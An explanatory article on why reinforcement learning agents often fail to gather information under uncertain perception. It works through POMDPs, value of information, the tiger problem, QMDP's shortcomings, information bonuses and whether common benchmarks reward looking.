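# How reinforcement learning agents gather information when perception is uncertain, and why they often do not

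## What the question is and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent to choose a sequence of actions that collects as much reward as possible. The agent may be a robot, a game-playing program or a language model operating a computer. Its sensors rarely give it all the information it needs, and some of what they give it is unreliable, such as a blurred camera image or a sentence partly masked by background noise. The agent can act on its best guess, or it can first gather information, which means taking an action during the task in order to learn more.

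Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discussed this question in one paragraph of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, while covering distributional change, the trouble a system has with inputs unlike those it trained on. Much of the work they reviewed tries to detect that trouble. They asked what an agent should do after detecting it, when it has reason to doubt its percept (its interpretation of its sensor input at one moment). They suggested that an agent in a noisy room could move closer to the person speaking. It could also try a potentially dangerous chemical reaction in a controlled environment, or practise listening to accented speech.

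Moving closer is a clarifying observation, an action the agent takes to get a new observation because its current percept is ambiguous. The trial reaction is a low-stakes experiment, a trial with minor or reversible consequences that comes before an action with serious or irreversible ones. Practice trains the perception system itself, and may not help the agent catch the sentence it has just missed.

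Humans do all of this routinely, the authors noted, but to their knowledge the reinforcement learning techniques of the time "make little effort to do so". They suggested this was "perhaps because popular RL environments are typically not rich enough" to require such careful handling of uncertainty. Both claims date from 2016, and they need different evidence. Checking the first means looking at what trained agents do, while the second depends on whether an agent that never acts to gather information would score just as well on the same tasks.

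If the guess is right, an ordinary algorithm should learn to look once it is trained on a task where looking helps. If it is wrong, or only partly right, agents will still guess instead of looking on richer tasks, and the training itself needs to change. One early sign points to the second possibility. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies robots that have to find objects in clutter, and reports that standard robot learning techniques "struggle to produce such active perception behaviors". The claim deserves some discount because the paper is introducing its own remedy, but it does concern tasks that clearly require looking.

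The 2016 remark concerned only learning. Planning research had addressed the problem long before. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a robot in an office building that may not know which floor it is on, and that might do best to read the signs on the wall before going anywhere. This robot starts with a complete and correct model of how its world behaves, but a learning agent usually has no such model and has to discover from reward that signs are worth reading.

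### A robot and a mug

Suppose a household robot is clearing a dinner table and sees a mug from the side. From there, the mug looks the same whether it is empty or full of cold coffee. The robot can put an empty mug upside down in the dishwasher straight away, but turning over a full one would spill coffee on the floor.

The state is everything about the kitchen that matters to what happens next, including whether there is coffee in the mug. The observation is what the sensors deliver at one step, here a side view and some joint positions. A policy is the rule that turns the information the agent has into an action, and an episode is one clearing of the table from start to finish. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

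$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, affects whether looking is worthwhile. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. So if the robot spends two steps raising its camera over the rim, it loses about 0.02, a small loss for keeping the floor dry. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and steps of a tenth of a second, Murphy points out, the agent in effect plans only about two seconds ahead. A look that takes ten seconds would then reduce everything after it to about 0.6 percent of its value ($0.95^{100}$), and almost any guess with a positive expected reward would be better. An engineer can therefore rule out looking unintentionally through the choice of $\gamma$ and step length.

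If each observation revealed the whole state, the problem would be a Markov decision process. The mug makes it a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent sees observations instead of the full state. Kaelbling and colleagues define a POMDP by its states, actions and observations, and three functions. The transition function gives the probability of each next state after an action, the reward function gives the expected reward, and the observation function gives the probability of each observation, given the action and the state it led to. For the mug, the observation function assigns the same side view to "full" and "empty" but different views from above, which is the only reason raising the camera is useful.

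This set-up does not treat looking as a special kind of action. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that, in general, every action both changes the world and informs the agent. For example, a robot that crashes into a wall has learned that it is in a dead end. Hu and colleagues use "active perception" for behaviour that only moves a sensor (raising the camera) and "interactive perception" for behaviour that also alters the world (lifting the mug a centimetre to feel its weight). It helps a builder to ask how much of an action's value would be lost if the agent never received the resulting observation. Raising the camera would lose all its value, while carrying the mug to the sink would keep most of it.

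The belief is the agent's set of probabilities over the hidden facts, given all it has seen and done. The agent updates it by Bayes' rule as observations arrive. The agent needs all of these probabilities because the most likely state alone doesn't show how uncertain it is. A robot that is 51 percent sure a mug is empty has the same best guess as one that is 99 percent sure, but only the second should put the mug in the dishwasher.

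Exact beliefs are impractical to compute in most realistic problems, so learned agents tend to use some form of memory instead. The simplest is a stack of the last few camera frames. A recurrent neural network, which passes a running summary from each step to the next, can retain information for longer. The robot needs some memory because, once it has looked into the mug and lowered its camera, it sees the same side view as before. A fixed rule from the current image to an action would make it raise the camera again every time.

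An agent with memory may still not gather information. Murphy writes that recurrent policies "typically will not plan to perform information-gathering actions", since they have no explicit notion of belief or uncertainty, but adds that the behaviour can arise through meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many tasks and learns to adapt to new ones. Poddar, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration*, trained policies that also keep no explicit belief, only a history of what happened. They report that an agent that has found nothing in place A goes on to B or C and doesn't return to A. These policies were trained on histories full of their own failed searches. So the lack of an explicit belief may make information gathering harder to learn, but it can't be the whole reason that agents fail to do it.

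### Doubt that a look can settle

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness that remains however much the agent learns. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data or a better look can reduce. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. No extra information settles a fair toss in advance, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. Someone who knows no Swahili may also give even odds on whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but a dictionary would settle the question, so this uncertainty is epistemic.

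The robot's uncertainty about whether the mug holds coffee is epistemic, but its uncertainty about which way a dropped teaspoon will bounce is, for practical purposes, aleatoric. Studying the teaspoon first would waste time. The distinction matters when the robot can wait, decline or investigate. If it had to act at once, the distinction would hardly matter, because the same probabilities would lead to the same choice.

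Whether uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic depends on the set-up. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two classes of object overlap when the learner has one measurement of each object, and separate cleanly when it has two. The overlap creates aleatoric uncertainty, which the second measurement removes. The mug example works the same way. Someone with a million side-view photographs of mugs would have to call the remaining doubt irreducible, since more of them would not help, but the robot can raise its camera. Uncertainty is irreducible only for a given set of measurements, and an agent that moves can change the set.

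When a vision model reports that its uncertainty about a mug is mostly aleatoric, a picture from above could still help, even though another from the same angle would not. A builder who takes the report to mean that looking again is pointless would miss this. However, Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that adding measurements generally makes a model harder to fit and increases the data it needs, and the same applies to adding a new angle. A robot that has never trained on mugs seen from above may learn nothing by raising its camera.

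Murphy distinguishes between an agent's ignorance of the present state (is this mug full?) and its ignorance of how its world works (do this family's thick stoneware mugs feel heavy even when empty?). The agent can answer the first question by looking, but answering the second takes experience with several mugs. If that answer stays fixed all evening, the designer can treat it as another hidden fact in the POMDP. Weighing a plainly empty mug before touching the doubtful one then also counts as information gathering.

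### Exploring in training and looking on the job

The word "exploration" causes much of the confusion in this area. In most of the reinforcement learning literature it means training exploration, which is trying varied actions during training so that the learning algorithm gets data from more of the environment. In the simplest method, epsilon-greedy, the agent picks a random action a small fraction of the time and otherwise picks the action it currently estimates to be best. Other methods give the agent an intrinsic reward, which is a training reward for novelty, learning or information, in addition to the task's own reward.

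*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the common arrangement, in which the agent gathers data in a training phase and those data yield a test policy whose only objective is to maximise reward. In the terms of *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022), an exploration policy collects training data for a separate exploitation policy. The exploitation policy is the one deployed, and training on data from exploration does not necessarily teach it to gather information itself.

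A method can explore heavily and still produce a policy that never looks. If every mug in the robot's simulator is empty, random actions may send the camera over the rim thousands of times, but the algorithm will correctly find that this wastes two steps. The finished policy will then tip every mug straight into the rack. The exploration worked, but looking had no benefit in this simulator.

Demonstrations can lead to the same result. Poddar and colleagues consider a teacher with privileged information, meaning facts that the deployed agent won't have. A teacher that knows which of three doors is the right one walks directly to it. A student that only copies the teacher learns to choose a door at random, and it doesn't use the fact that its last choice was wrong.

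Conversely, a policy can look carefully without any exploration bonus. In *Bayesian Residual Policy Optimization* (2020), the agent receives its belief as an input and training maximises long-run return over beliefs, so training already favours looking when the information adds more return than looking loses. The paper also tests a bonus for gaining information, at several strengths. Too strong a bonus made the agent over-explore and perform worse. Crashing into a door is very informative about that door, and a large enough bonus outweighed the penalty for crashing.

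The same experiments show that the two are related, because a policy can learn that using its sensors helps only if something in training makes it try them. On three of the tasks, two rival methods learned nothing without a bonus. With a bonus, they began to use their sensors but then stopped improving.

Training exploration is also no substitute for a low-stakes experiment. Amodei and colleagues pointed out that common exploration rules such as epsilon-greedy do nothing to avoid dangerous situations. A robot that explores by upending mugs at random will spill whatever is in them, while lifting a mug slightly first would be a low-stakes experiment. Practice, as in the accented-speech case, falls between the two, since the agent chooses the experience on purpose, as it does when it takes a look, but the benefit comes through later learning.

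### What a builder has to do

The first step is to work out how much looking is worth. If spilling coffee did no harm, a robot that never checked the mug would be behaving correctly and would need no fixing. If looking is worthwhile in the real kitchen, the builder has to check that it is also worthwhile in the training task, because no algorithm can learn the habit in a simulator where every mug is empty. The 2016 guess about popular environments is the same check applied to a whole field's benchmarks.

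The agent also needs some way to represent what it doesn't know. Amodei and colleagues noted that speech systems trained on clean recordings do badly on noisy ones and are often highly confident in their mistakes. An agent built on such a system would have no cue to move closer to the speaker when it confidently misheard.

It makes sense to train clarifying observations, low-stakes experiments and practice only after that, and each needs its own kind of experience. Training may still produce a policy that never looks. The builder then has to find out why. The cause could be the discount factor, the memory, the teacher, or that the agent never tried looking often enough to benefit from it. Finally, the builder tests the robot on mugs it hasn't seen before, some plainly empty and some not, and counts how often it failed to look when it needed to and how often it looked unnecessarily.

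## Working out whether an observation is worth its cost

Looking into the mug only helps if the robot might act differently afterwards. If it would carry the mug to the sink whatever it saw, it would gain nothing by looking. To calculate the value of looking, a designer has to work out how the observation could change the robot's belief, and how the new belief would change its next action.

Bayes' rule covers the belief. Suppose an agent with belief $b$ takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$. Kaelbling and colleagues write its new probability for each state $s'$ as

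$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

where $T$ is the transition function and $O$ the observation function. The sum predicts where the action has left the world. Multiplying by $O$ favours the states in which the observation was likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

They illustrate the rule with a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical. A move succeeds 90 percent of the time and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that would hit the end of the corridor stays put. The agent starts out equally likely to be in any of the three identical squares, moves east and doesn't see the goal. Its probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east a second time, again without seeing the goal, they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The agent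 has learned a good deal about where it is from moving and not seeing the goal, without taking any action just to sense.

To get from beliefs to a price, let $Q(b,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ with belief $b$ and acting as well as possible afterwards, and let $b_o$ be the belief after observation $o$. The value of information is then

$$\mathrm{VOI}(b) = \sum_o \Pr(o \mid b)\,\max_a Q(b_o,a) \;-\; \max_a Q(b,a)$$

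In the first term, the agent chooses its action after seeing the result, and in the second it chooses one action for all possible results. The difference is never negative if the agent's model is correct, since the agent could always ignore what it saw. An observation is worth making when the difference exceeds its cost. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, trace the idea to Howard's information value theory of 1966. For a whole task, they compare the best plan that uses its observations at every step (a closed-loop plan) with the best plan that ignores them (an open-loop plan).

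### The tiger problem

Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate this calculation with a small problem. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of -100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of -1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85 percent of the time. In the version used here, rewards are not discounted, and the agent must eventually open a door, which ends the episode.

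If the agent opens a door without listening, its expected return is $0.5 \times 10 - 0.5 \times 100 = -45$. If it listens once and opens the door that is more likely to be safe, its expected return is $0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 100 - 1 = -7.5$. Before the penalty of 1 for listening, the report raises the expected return from −45 to −6.5, so its value of information is 38.5, which exceeds the penalty.

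The agent still loses on average, but it can go on listening. Under Bayes' rule, a report of "left" and a report of "right" cancel exactly, so the belief depends only on the lead, meaning how many more reports there have been for one side than for the other. With a lead of $k$, the probability that the reports favour the correct side is

$$P_k = \frac{0.85^k}{0.85^k + 0.15^k}$$

Suppose the agent waits for a lead of two. Its listens then come in pairs. Two reports agree with probability $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$, and if they disagree the agent is back where it started. So it needs $1/0.745 = 1.34$ pairs on average, or 2.68 listens. Reports that agree are right with probability $0.7225/0.745 = 0.970$. The expected return, before rounding these figures, is

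$$0.970 \times 10 - 0.030 \times 100 - 2.68 = 3.99$$

Longer leads need a slightly different argument. Each listen moves the lead towards the correct side by $0.85 - 0.15 = 0.7$ on average. When the agent stops, the lead is $k$ in the right direction with probability $P_k$ and $k$ in the wrong direction otherwise, which averages $k(2P_k - 1)$. Dividing one by the other gives the expected number of listens, and the return follows:

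$$N_k = \frac{k(2P_k - 1)}{0.7}, \qquad R_k = 10P_k - 100(1 - P_k) - N_k$$

For a lead of three, $P_3$ is 0.9945 and $N_3$ is 4.24, so the return is $9.945 - 0.547 - 4.239 = 5.16$.

| When the agent opens a door | Chance of the safe door | Expected listens | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 50% | 0 | −45 |
| After one listen | 85% | 1 | −7.5 |
| With a lead of two | 96.98% | 2.68 | 3.99 |
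| With a lead of three | 99.45% | 4.24 | 5.16 |
| With a lead of four | 99.90% | 5.70 | 4.19 |

No rule does better than listening until the lead reaches three and then opening the door. With a lead of two, opening is worth 6.68, while listening until the lead reaches three is worth 7.84. The extra listening takes 1.55 more listens on average, each with a penalty of 1, and improves the expected outcome of opening by 2.72. Going on to a lead of four takes another 1.46 listens and adds only 0.49. With a lead of three, opening is worth 9.40. Even if one more listen removed all doubt, the agent would get 10 minus the penalty of 1, which is 9. A higher penalty for listening would eventually favour shorter leads.

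Evaluating the listens one at a time gives a badly wrong answer. Suppose the agent has heard one report and is considering one more before it opens a door. If the second report agrees with the first, the agent opens the door it already favoured. If the second disagrees, the odds are even again and it has no reason to switch. Neither result improves its choice, so the value of information is exactly zero, and an agent that looked only this far ahead would open a door immediately and average −7.5. But two more listens together have a value of information of 9.82 and reduce the reward by only 2, because two contrary reports would make the agent switch doors. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that optimal behaviour in a POMDP takes something like a value-of-information calculation, "only more complex", and the need to consider several observations together is one of the complications. The household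 robot has the same problem if it must push a plate aside before it can see into the mug, because it will find no value in the push unless it plans as far ahead as the look.

Kaelbling and colleagues solve a version with an unlimited horizon, in which the game restarts after each door with the tiger placed at random, and later rewards count for less. The best rule in this version is to wait for a lead of two. If opening a door also takes a step, an agent that waits for two averages a reward of about 1.08 per step, compared with about 0.98 for one that waits for three. The extra listening makes each door safer but delays the next reward. So to work out what a sensor is worth, a builder needs to know what else the agent could do with its time.

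To follow either rule, the agent only has to count reports, without calculating any probabilities. This is one way a learned policy with a small memory and no explicit belief can still gather information. But the policy needs more memory as the sensor gets worse. When Kaelbling and colleagues reduced the accuracy of listening to 65 percent, the lead their agent needed rose from two to five.

### A planner that expects all doubt to vanish

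Many planners avoid this kind of calculation. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced a popular shortcut known as QMDP. The planner first solves the problem as though the agent could see the full state, which gives a value $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$ for each action in each state. It then averages these values over the belief:

$$Q(b,a) \approx \sum_s b(s)\,Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$$

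The average accounts for what the agent doesn't know now, but each $Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$ is calculated as if the agent will see everything from the next step onwards. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes this as letting "all partial observability disappear after a single step", and notes that the resulting value is an upper bound on the true one. QMDP therefore gives the agent no reason to give up reward for information, because the calculation assumes the agent will have the same information at the next step without acting to get it.

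QMDP nevertheless does very well on the tiger problem. An agent that knew where the tiger was would collect 10, so QMDP rates listening at $-1 + 10 = 9$. It rates opening a door at −45 with even odds, −6.5 with a lead of one and 6.68 with a lead of two, so it listens in all three cases. With a lead of three, opening is worth 9.40 and it opens the door, which is the best rule. It finds this rule by luck, because it values listening only as a way to put off the decision until the uncertainty has gone, and in this problem listening happens to be the only way to do that.

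If the agent also has a "wait" action that gives zero reward and reveals nothing, QMDP values waiting at $0 + 10 = 10$, listening at 9, and opening a door at less than 10 unless the agent is certain. An uncertain agent therefore waits, and because waiting leaves its belief unchanged, it waits forever. Its return is 0, whereas listening properly would have earned 5.16. Discounting would not make it listen, because a discount factor shrinks the imagined 10 equally for both actions, so waiting still scores 1 higher.

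*Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls any reduction of uncertainty under QMDP "merely incidental". In the original tiger problem, QMDP still listens the ideal number of times, so a builder who tested it only there would wrongly conclude that it accounts for the value of information.

*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) describes the failure more generally. Planners of this type do not take actions that an optimal agent would never take if it could see the whole state. Raising the camera over the mug is one such action, since a robot that already knew whether the mug was full would have no reason to do it. Similarly, the privileged teacher already knows which door is correct, so it walks straight there and never demonstrates looking.

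### Why exact solutions do not scale

The obvious alternative is to solve the POMDP exactly, which is easy for the tiger problem. For larger problems, the number of possible plans becomes unmanageable. A plan specifies a first action, then an action for each observation that might follow, and so on. With three actions and two possible observations, a two-step plan involves three choices, so there are $3^3 = 27$ possible plans. A four-step plan involves 15 choices, which allows about 14 million plans, and a ten-step plan involves 1,023, which allows roughly $10^{488}$.

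Most of these plans are useless because they are not the best choice for any belief. In the tiger problem, Kaelbling and colleagues found that only five two-step plans are best for some belief, and their algorithm saves work by not building most of the others. In some problems, though, the number of useful plans keeps growing with every added step.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the difficulty lies in the problem itself and not just in the known algorithms. When the agent sees the full state, a computer can find the best policy in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The partially observed version is PSPACE-complete. It is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time, and few computer scientists expect it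 to have a polynomial-time solution. Even after unlimited computation beforehand, an agent probably could not carry out the best policy efficiently as it went along.

They also considered an agent that receives no observations. Planning for this agent is NP-complete, which is still hard but probably less so. Observations make planning harder because the plan must cover every observation the agent might receive. Accepting a good policy instead of the best one doesn't remove the difficulty, since *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that fast algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a return within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the optimum.

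These results concern the worst case over all POMDPs. A particular kitchen may be much easier, and the tiger problem certainly is. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, point out that most of the classic planning problems are so small that modern neural networks approximate them easily. The hardness results rule out a general procedure that a builder could run on any task to get the correct value of every observation.

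Practical planners therefore sample some possible futures and ignore the rest. Laouar and colleagues observe that when there are many possible observations, such planners tend to search only a few steps ahead and produce short-sighted plans. In the tiger problem, a planner that considers only one listen at a time stops after the first report. So a shallow search can make an agent gather too little information even when its model and rewards are correct.

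Their remedy is to use the value of information to decide where to focus planning effort. At each belief, the planner compares the value of continuing with the next observation and without it. If ignoring the observation loses no more than a chosen fraction $\kappa$ of the value, the planner ignores it and doesn't have to consider each possible result separately. With three actions and two observations, there are about 60 million possible histories after ten steps, but only 59,049 if the agent ignores every observation. The planner can use the time saved to search further ahead. In simulation, their algorithm outperformed the methods they compared it with on several benchmark problems. They also prove a limit on how much return the shortcut can lose, but the limit is loose. With rewards of up to 100, a discount factor of 0.95 and a threshold of 1 percent, it allows a long-run loss of up to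 400, which is too high to be useful when the prize is 10.

### Whether to reward information itself

Since agents so often undervalue information, a designer might simply pay them for it. Researchers disagree about whether this is a good idea. The case against starts from the fact that an agent maximising its return already pays the right price for information. Kaelbling and colleagues turn a POMDP into an ordinary decision problem whose states are beliefs, and define the reward for a belief as the average of the ordinary rewards:

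$$\rho(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a)$$

The best policy for this new problem is also the best policy for the original one. The tiger agent listened 4.24 times on average, although it received no reward for gaining knowledge. If an agent is already acting optimally, adding a reward for information can't raise its return on the task and might lower it.

Gathering information that an agent can't use lowers its return. Suppose there is a coin under a cup beside the two doors, and lifting the cup to see which side is up has the same penalty as listening. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. Lifting the cup removes 1 bit of uncertainty, while the first listen removes only 0.39 bits. An agent that ranked its actions by how much they reduced entropy would lift the cup first, though the coin has nothing to do with the tiger. Laouar and colleagues make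 this objection to planners that use entropy to direct their search. Entropy alone doesn't determine the value of information, because two observations can lead to very different beliefs while the best action stays the same. In the experiments with information bonuses described earlier, the agents that crashed into doors to learn about them had a similar problem.

An observation is easiest to justify when knowledge is the whole point of the task. *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2025) studies an observer that has to work out which of several goals a moving actor is heading for. In the introductory example, there are two possible goals and the observer can place a single monitor on the map. A monitor on a square that lies on the way to both goals will very probably detect the actor but reveal almost nothing about which goal it is heading for. If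 the square is on the way to only one goal, a detection points to that goal and no detection points to the other. The observer does not have to act on what it learns, so there is no later action for an ordinary reward to depend on.

Zhang and colleagues therefore base the reward on the observer's belief. Researchers call a POMDP with this kind of reward a $\rho$-POMDP. Its reward doesn't have to be an average like the one above. It could be the negative of the entropy, for example, which is highest when the agent is certain. Solving a $\rho$-POMDP takes more computation than solving an ordinary POMDP, according to 2010 work by Araya and colleagues that Zhang and colleagues cite.

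A designer can often avoid the extra machinery of rewarding beliefs by having the agent announce an answer and rewarding it for being right. Zhang and colleagues object that Amato and Baisero's earlier treatment of the same problem relied on a hand-designed reward that required a lot of domain knowledge. That is a real drawback, but designing the reward by hand also lets the designer specify which mistakes matter most, whereas entropy treats all mistakes alike. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that attaching their averaged reward to a belief is safe because the belief comes from a correct model of the world. A learned model may be overconfident, and a reward for low entropy would then reward the agent for its overconfidence.

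Short-sighted planning is a different reason for rewarding information, and the tiger problem shows that such a reward can work. Suppose a planner that considers only one listen at a time gets a bonus for each bit of uncertainty it expects to remove. With a lead of one, it expects the next listen to remove about 0.21 bits, so a bonus above 4.8 per bit is enough to outweigh the penalty for listening. With a lead of two, the next listen is worth 0.050 bits, and the bonus has to exceed about 20. With a lead of three, it would have to exceed 105. So any bonus between 20 and 105 per bit makes this planner follow the best rule, and its return on the task rises from −7.5 to 5.16. A bonus below 4.8 changes nothing, and one above 105 makes it listen too much.

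Exact planning is impractical for most realistic tasks, so nearly every agent is short-sighted to some extent. Making up for this seems a better reason for an information bonus than any claim that information is good in itself. It also suggests that a builder can set the bonus by trying several sizes and keeping the one with the highest return on the task itself, leaving the bonus out of the score. The range from 20 to 105 came from already knowing the solution to the tiger problem, and a builder won't know the solution to a real task.

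Active inference, a theory that came out of neuroscience, makes the payment part of the agent's basic objective. The agent chooses the policy $\pi$ with the lowest expected free energy, which *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (2020) splits into two parts for a future step $\tau$. In standard notation:

$$G(\pi,\tau) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(o_\tau \mid \pi)}\big[\ln p(o_\tau)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{q(o_\tau \mid \pi)}\Big[D_{KL}\big(q(s_\tau \mid o_\tau,\pi)\,\|\,q(s_\tau \mid \pi)\big)\Big]$$

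The distribution $p$ describes the observations the agent prefers, so the first part, called instrumental value, favours policies that are likely to produce them. In the second part, called epistemic value, $D_{KL}$ measures how far an observation would shift the agent's belief about the state, and its average is the information the agent expects to gain.

This formula measures preferences and information in the same units, so the designer doesn't have to choose a separate bonus for information, but the strength of the preferences still sets an exchange rate between information and reward. If the designer of a tiger agent sets the logarithm of each preference equal to the corresponding reward, apart from a constant, a bit of information is worth 0.69 units of reward. That is far below the 4.8 units needed for the short-sighted planner to listen a second time. Weaker preferences would make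 information count for more.

*Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (Millidge, Tschantz and colleagues, 2020) traces the information term in expected free energy to how its inventors defined the objective. In active inference, an agent perceives by minimising its variational free energy, an upper bound on how surprising its observations are. Millidge and colleagues show that expected free energy is not a direct extension of this quantity into the future, although it looks like one. They derive what they consider a more natural extension, the free energy of the future, which contains no reward for gaining information. Expected free energy equals the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain, so its reward for seeking information was added by definition and doesn't follow from avoiding surprise.

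Millidge and colleagues still regard seeking information as desirable, and they propose another objective, the free energy of the expected future, which is meant to keep the information term and give it a principled origin. But their argument weakens the claim that a deeper principle requires an agent to value information for its own sake, so a designer who adds the term still has to show that it helps.

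Approximation can also make the term unreliable in practice. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) examines the version of epistemic value that has most influenced agents built from deep networks. In one case the value falls as observations become less informative, as intended, but in another it is strongly negative, and maximising it does not promote exploration. A true expected information gain can never be negative, so a negative value means the approximation is no longer measuring information gain. A builder can check for this on the tiger problem before using the term on a robot, because the correct value for the first listen is known to be 0.39 bits.

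## Checking whether a benchmark rewards looking

The tiger problem is small enough for anyone to work out the value of a look by hand. A benchmark usually comes as a simulator and a scoring rule, and nobody has calculated what an observation in it is worth. A builder can still find out whether looking matters by asking three questions:

- Does a fact that the agent can't see change which action is best?
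- Can the agent reveal that fact by doing something it would not otherwise do?
- Does revealing it earn more reward, before the episode ends, than it gives up?

For the mug on the dinner table, all three answers are yes. The simulator with only empty mugs fails the first question. If every mug had a sealed lid, the robot would learn nothing by raising its camera. If the episode ended before the robot reached the dishwasher, it could not use what it had seen.

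The hidden fact also has to vary between episodes. If it were always the same, the policy would learn it during training, as it would learn the layout of a maze that never changes.

| Task | Is a relevant fact hidden? | Must the agent go out of its way to reveal it? | Does that pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari with four stacked frames | Rarely | – | – |
| MuJoCo control with the full state | No | – | – |
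| MuJoCo control with velocities masked | Yes, how fast each part is moving | No, the next reading reveals it | – |
| Navigation mazes | Yes, the goal or the agent's own position | Sometimes | Depends on the layout and the discount factor |

### Atari and MuJoCo

The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of games for the Atari 2600 console, has been a standard test since 2013. A single frame can show where a ball is but not which way it is moving, so agents usually receive the last four frames together. *POPGym* (Morad, Kortvelesy and colleagues, 2023) classes most Atari games as fully observable and notes that stacking four frames is enough for games in which speed matters. Even *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player moves between many rooms, hides little, because the score and inventory are on the screen. An agent that receives only one frame at a time can't tell which way things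 are moving, but the next frame supplies that information whatever the agent does, so the agent needs a memory but has no reason to act to gather information.

MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which agents learn to move jointed bodies, such as the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker. Its observations are short lists of numbers covering joint angles, angular velocities and the motion of the centre of mass (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *From Pixels to Digital Agents*), and they leave out nothing that matters. In *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) conclude that Atari and MuJoCo both "require minimal memory and short-term credit assignment". Credit assignment means working out which earlier action led to a later reward. It is usually the hard part of learning to look, because looking earns no immediate reward.

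Researchers often make MuJoCo tasks partially observable by masking part of the state. If they hide the velocities, the agent can recover them by comparing two successive positions, and Ni and colleagues estimate that this takes a memory of two steps. If they hide the positions, the agent has to add up velocities over time. Either way, the agent receives the information while walking or balancing, so it never has to choose between doing the task and gathering information.

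Some masked tasks may not require the agent to recover what is hidden. Morad and colleagues tested a network that had no memory but received a count of the steps so far. It nearly solved the easy version of a pole-balancing task with the positions hidden, although the step count doesn't reveal where the cart is or how far the pole is leaning. They call the result "entirely unexpected". A good score on such a task is weak evidence that an agent can manage uncertainty.

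### Mazes

Even in a maze, an agent may find the information it needs without ever deciding to look for it, because walking around both reveals the goal and takes the agent there. A maze may therefore be a weaker test than it seems, even though the agent can't see the goal at first and the goal's location affects which way it should turn.

Morad and colleagues compared 13 network designs, 11 of them with memory, on a suite that included two kinds of randomly generated maze. The agent earned reward for each new square it reached in one kind, and had to find its way out of the other. It could see only the squares next to it. A plain network without memory scored highest on almost all the navigation tasks.

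Their explanation is wall-following. A person who keeps one hand on the wall of a maze without loops will eventually walk through all of it, without remembering anything. In a maze with loops, the same rule can lead in circles, but a policy that acts with a little randomness will eventually break out. They add that two earlier studies of robot navigation found memory-free agents following walls in real buildings, with surprisingly good results.

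The ranking is less certain than the explanation. They used one training algorithm with conservative settings and ran three trials per setting, so better training might have helped the networks with memory. Tao and colleagues, by contrast, found that agents with memory beat agents without it in two mazes with fixed layouts, where the start and goal changed every episode and the agent saw only the six squares in front of it. Once an agent in these mazes has worked out where it is, it can use the layout it learned in training, which wall-following can't do. The agents needed a lot of experience per update to learn this, from 256 parallel copies of the smaller maze and 512 of the larger one. Tao and colleagues left a third, larger maze out of their suite because it was too difficult.

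### Comparing agents that see more with agents that see less

Researchers can easily misjudge what a task requires if they only read its rules. Tao and colleagues propose an experimental check, which they used to choose the tasks for their suite, POBAX. They call a task memory improvable if an agent with more information about the state scores higher than an agent with less, other factors being roughly equal. In *Battleship*, for example, the agent fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. They compare an agent that learns only whether its last shot hit with one that sees a record of all its hits and misses. The gap between their scores is roughly what a good memory could add. Showing the agent the ships as well gives an upper limit on the score, which is often out of reach for any agent that has to find them.

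The check fails if the agents differ in anything besides the information they receive. On masked MuJoCo tasks, agents with the full state more often than not did worse than agents with partial observations, although one would expect them to do best. On Ant and Walker, recurrent agents that saw only positions beat memoryless agents that received the full state.

Missing information can't explain this result, since the losing agents could see the full state. The two groups also used different types of network, and the recurrent type seems to have learned these tasks better for some reason unrelated to hidden information. If the researchers had only compared agents with and without memory on the masked version, they might have credited the whole improvement to memory. When they added the velocity-only versions of Walker and HalfCheetah to POBAX, they gave the full-state agent a recurrent network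 too.

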